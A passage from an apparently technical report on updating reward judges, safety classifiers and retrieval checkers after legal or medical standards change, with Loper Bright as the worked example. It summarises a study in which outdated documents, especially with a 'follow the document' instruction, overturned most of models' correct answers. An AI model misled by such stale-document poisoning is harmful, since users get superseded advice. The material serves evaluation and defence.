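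OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the same idea to safety rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels, so a new rule requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers supply the rules along with the text to check. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, which lets it change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some recent launches, this kind of checking accounted for as much as 16% of total computing power.

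OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several sets of rules at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, the smaller one in 43.6% and GPT-5 in 43.2%. These scores are lower than the accuracy on each set because one wrong label fails the whole case. If there were five sets and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each set.

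OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the safeguard models, so a project could use a model that reads the rules right after the standards change, then return to a trained classifier once it has enough new labels. The safeguard models' written reasoning can misstate the rules, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the current ones.

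### When the text contradicts the judge's training

*Loper Bright* removed a rule that a reward judge has seen many times. *LPG* (2026), a study of safety classifiers that read rules, tested a similar change. The researchers took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe", and had the models check the texts again. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically for this task, did so in only 36%, probably because it had learned to recognise certain violations without consulting the list. A reward judge that did the same would keep enforcing criteria that its developer had deleted.

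Replacing a rule can fail in the same way. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the original reference answer given to judges. The judges graded less accurately when the new reference contradicted their knowledge but lost almost no accuracy when it matched, so they could do the task but relied on their memory instead of the reference. *Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that it may be worse in stronger models, so upgrading the judge is not a reliable fix.

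A criterion that states both the old and the new rule may work better. It could say, "States that judges decide for themselves what the statute means. An answer that expects the court to defer to the agency gives the law as it stood before June 2024 and fails." In the next study, a judge that saw both answers rarely mistook an outdated answer for a current one.

### Outdated documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) presents 317 cases in which an official source had reversed an earlier answer. The cases cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the rules of online platforms (70). The researchers first asked each question without documents, then added one outdated document and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

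In medicine, a document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, four open models lost between 66% and 91% of their correct answers in medicine and between 20% and 62% in law. Larger models were not consistently safer. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

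The researchers then tested whether models can tell when a document no longer applies. For 50 of the reversals, they showed models the same document twice and changed only the date of the question. One date was when the document was still valid, and the other was later. A model succeeds if it switches from the old answer to the current one. The table gives the net share of questions on which each model did so.

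| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 94% | 100% |

A publication date shows when someone wrote a document but not when it stopped applying. The large models used an explicit end date almost perfectly, while the small ones often ignored it. Models sometimes labelled a document as superseded and followed it anyway.

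The researchers used an automatic judge to label free-text answers as current, superseded or unclear. They gave the judge both the current and the superseded reference answer for each question. It matched human labels on 185 of 200 responses, and it labelled as current only one of the 72 responses that people had labelled superseded. The human labellers were PhD students. The researchers did not test a judge given only the current answer, so they don't know whether providing both helps.

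The models here relied on the text over their memory, which seems to conflict with the studies of judges, where models did the opposite. The tasks differ, since the judges were grading and these models were answering questions. An outdated document also repeats something that used to be true, so the model may have seen similar claims in training. Developers can't predict which way their own judge will err, so they should test it on both a new rule and an outdated document.

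### What this means for fact-checking rewards

A reward that checks claims against retrieved documents can favor wrong claims over correct ones when a document is out of date. If the search returns the 2020 textbook, the checker marks "the court will defer to the agency" as supported and the correct statement as contradicted. If the reward has a gate on contradicted claims, the correct memo gets no reward. Developers usually tell such checkers to rely only on the evidence supplied. This resembles the instruction that roughly doubled the damage in medicine, but Ahmed and colleagues tested models that answer questions, so the size of the effect on a checker is unknown.

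The safest remedy is to remove outdated documents before they reach the checker. In the same study, a program that ranked documents by relevance, date and signs that they had been replaced reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top of the ranking. Any old document that has to stay in the collection, for example to answer questions about past events, should be marked with the date it stopped applying and what replaced it.

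Baichuan's checker reuses stored verdicts to save searches. When standards change, the developer of such a checker has to delete the affected verdicts as well as update the documents. After *Loper Bright*, for example, a legal checker that reused old verdicts would keep approving outdated claims about deference even if every document were up to date.

### Working through one change

For a legal project, the update after *Loper Bright* could go as follows:

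1. A lawyer reads the decision and writes down the old rule, the new rule, its date and its scope. The Court left in place earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. The decision also concerns federal courts, and states have their own rules on deference.
2. Developers search the preference pairs, criteria, reference answers, documents and stored verdicts. Searching for "Chevron" misses answers that apply the rule without naming it, so a language model flags everything about how agencies interpret statutes.
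3. They withdraw the flagged pairs and criteria from training at once. A missing pair teaches nothing, while an outdated one teaches the wrong law.
4. The lawyer sorts the flagged items and corrects those that are worth keeping.
5. Developers test the old reward on a set of questions about the change, to confirm that the set detects the error.
6. They retrain the reward model, then run this test again together with the general tests from before.

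The fourth step takes most of the lawyer's time:

| What the lawyer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer relies on deference and the other applies the new rule | Compare them again, and usually reverse the label |
| Both answers rely on deference | Withdraw the pair or write a new answer |
| An answer mentions *Chevron* only as history | Keep the pair |
| The question concerns state law | Check that state's rule |
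| A criterion gives points for applying *Chevron* | Rewrite it and quote the new decision |

A lawyer should compare the flagged pairs again. Reversing the labels automatically would be quicker, but an answer may have been rejected for a reason unrelated to the changed standard, such as an invented case. Comparing 200 pairs again takes about 23 hours. The lawyer should also read a random sample of items that the search didn't flag. If none of 300 sampled items is affected, probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged items are.

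Like the test for dangerous errors, the test for the change in standards needs look-alike cases. Some questions should get a new answer, such as whether a federal court will accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Similar questions should keep their old answer, such as whether a 2010 ruling that upheld an agency's regulation still stands.

### Keeping records

Finding the affected items is much easier if every pair, criterion and document points to the standard behind it. For this change, the record could look like this:

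| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means |
| Source | *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, with a saved copy |
| Jurisdiction | US federal courts |
| Valid from | 28 June 2024 |
| Valid until | Open |
| Replaces | Deference under *Chevron* |
| Linked items | Numbers of the pairs, criteria and documents |
| Versions | Rubric 14, judge prompt 6, name and revision of the judge model |
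| Test for the change | Name of the question set and latest result |

The saved copy matters because official pages move or disappear. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically and succeeded with only 39. The version numbers show whether a change in scores came from the rubric, the prompt or the judge. If the judge is a hosted model without a fixed revision, its provider can change it without notice, so developers should regularly have it score a few answers with known scores to detect changes.

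Developers should close old entries with an end date instead of overwriting them. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) used a record kept this way to separate two kinds of error in a system that answers business questions. A wrong answer that was right when the system last fetched its data is due to outdated data, while one that was already wrong then has another cause. A legal project can sort its reward's mistakes the same way to see whether it needs to look for more old labels or fix the judge.

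In the same study, with data first fetched 28 days earlier, the system gave outdated answers to 4 of 180 questions when it refreshed each source on a schedule, and to 45 when it did not. The data were simulated records of software licences, so the numbers won't apply to law or medicine. The schedule should depend on how often a source changes. A project might check for new court decisions every day and for revised clinical guidelines every month.

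### Transition periods and conflicting guidelines

Two different answers can be correct during a transition. Suppose a legislature shortens the deadline for filing a claim from three years to two, but only for injuries after 1 January. A client injured in December still has three years, and one injured in February has two. The reward can score these answers correctly only if the question gives the date and place of the injury. If it doesn't, the criterion should reward an answer that asks for the date or explains both cases.

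Pairs of questions that differ only in the date are a good test of whether a judge applies the right standard for each date. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses this design for image filters. It keeps the image the same, changes the rules, and gives a model credit only if it is right under both sets of rules. A judge that always expects a two-year deadline would get half of the deadline questions right but none of the pairs.

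Developers also need to plan for the time between training and use. A policy that finishes training in November may still be answering questions in March. If a new rule takes effect in January, the training questions should state their dates and cover the periods before and after the change.

Guidelines can also conflict permanently, for example when one medical society recommends a screening test from age 40 and another from age 50. Designers can handle these conflicts like other disagreements between experts. A project for a hospital can follow the guideline the hospital has adopted and record the hospital as the jurisdiction. For a general assistant, the rubric could give points for naming both recommendations and explaining what the choice depends on, but not for preferring either age.

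### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration takes fewer resources than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs so that predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared the two on 1.35 million American loans. The models predicted which borrowers would default in each year from 2010 to 2018. In the table, ranking is the probability that a model rates a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who doesn't.

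| Update | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None after 2009 | 60.8% | 3.5% |
| Recalibrated every year | 60.8% | 2.6% |
| Retrained every year on the previous three years | 66.1% | 2.5% |
| Retrained once and recalibrated twice, when the data shifted | 64.1% | 3.2% |

Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but left the ranking almost unchanged, because it stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order. So it can't move the new legal answer above the old one. It is useful when the order is still right but the gaps between scores are too large or too small, which matters, for example, when a developer adds the score to other penalties.

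This evidence comes from an unpolished preprint that tested ordinary predictive models, not language models, on one dataset. Its method for deciding when to update would also fail in the legal example, because it does nothing while the incoming data look the same as before, even if accuracy has fallen. Clients ask the same questions before and after a ruling, so the court's decision itself has to trigger the update.

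Retraining on recent data has a similar weakness. If a project uses the last three years of labels and the law changed a year ago, about two thirds of the labels reflect the old law. The developer still has to find and remove them.

### Methods that claim to adapt

Jin and colleagues present their medical method, MR-RML, as a solution to changing standards, but they did not test it on a revised guideline, and they list real-time adaptation to guideline updates as future work. The design also makes quick updates difficult because the reward model learns guidelines from the example answers and stores them in its weights. The written dimensions are too general to contain specific rules, so editing them would not change a recommended dose. A new guideline would require new criteria and answers for the affected topics, followed by retraining.

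Neither Jin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues changed a professional standard and then measured whether the reward and the policy changed with it. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could train a reward and a policy on labels from before a known reversal, then update the reward in each of the three places. For each update, they would count the expert hours it takes and how often the policy still gives the old answer. The 317 reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected would be a good starting point.

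### The policy needs its own update

Correcting the reward does not change a policy that has finished training. The policy will keep predicting deference until the developer retrains it, and even then it may learn slowly. GRPO cannot correct a mistake that every answer in a group shares. If 1% of the policy's answers apply the new rule, only 15% of groups of 16 will contain such an answer. Training the policy to imitate a few hundred correct answers first would give GRPO more groups with a correct answer to reinforce.

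Until then, the quickest correction is to put the current rule in the prompt. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models an up-to-date document and told them to follow it, the models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including nearly all those they had got wrong without it. This works only when the system finds the right document, so before releasing an updated policy, developers should run the test for the change both with and without the current rule in the prompt.
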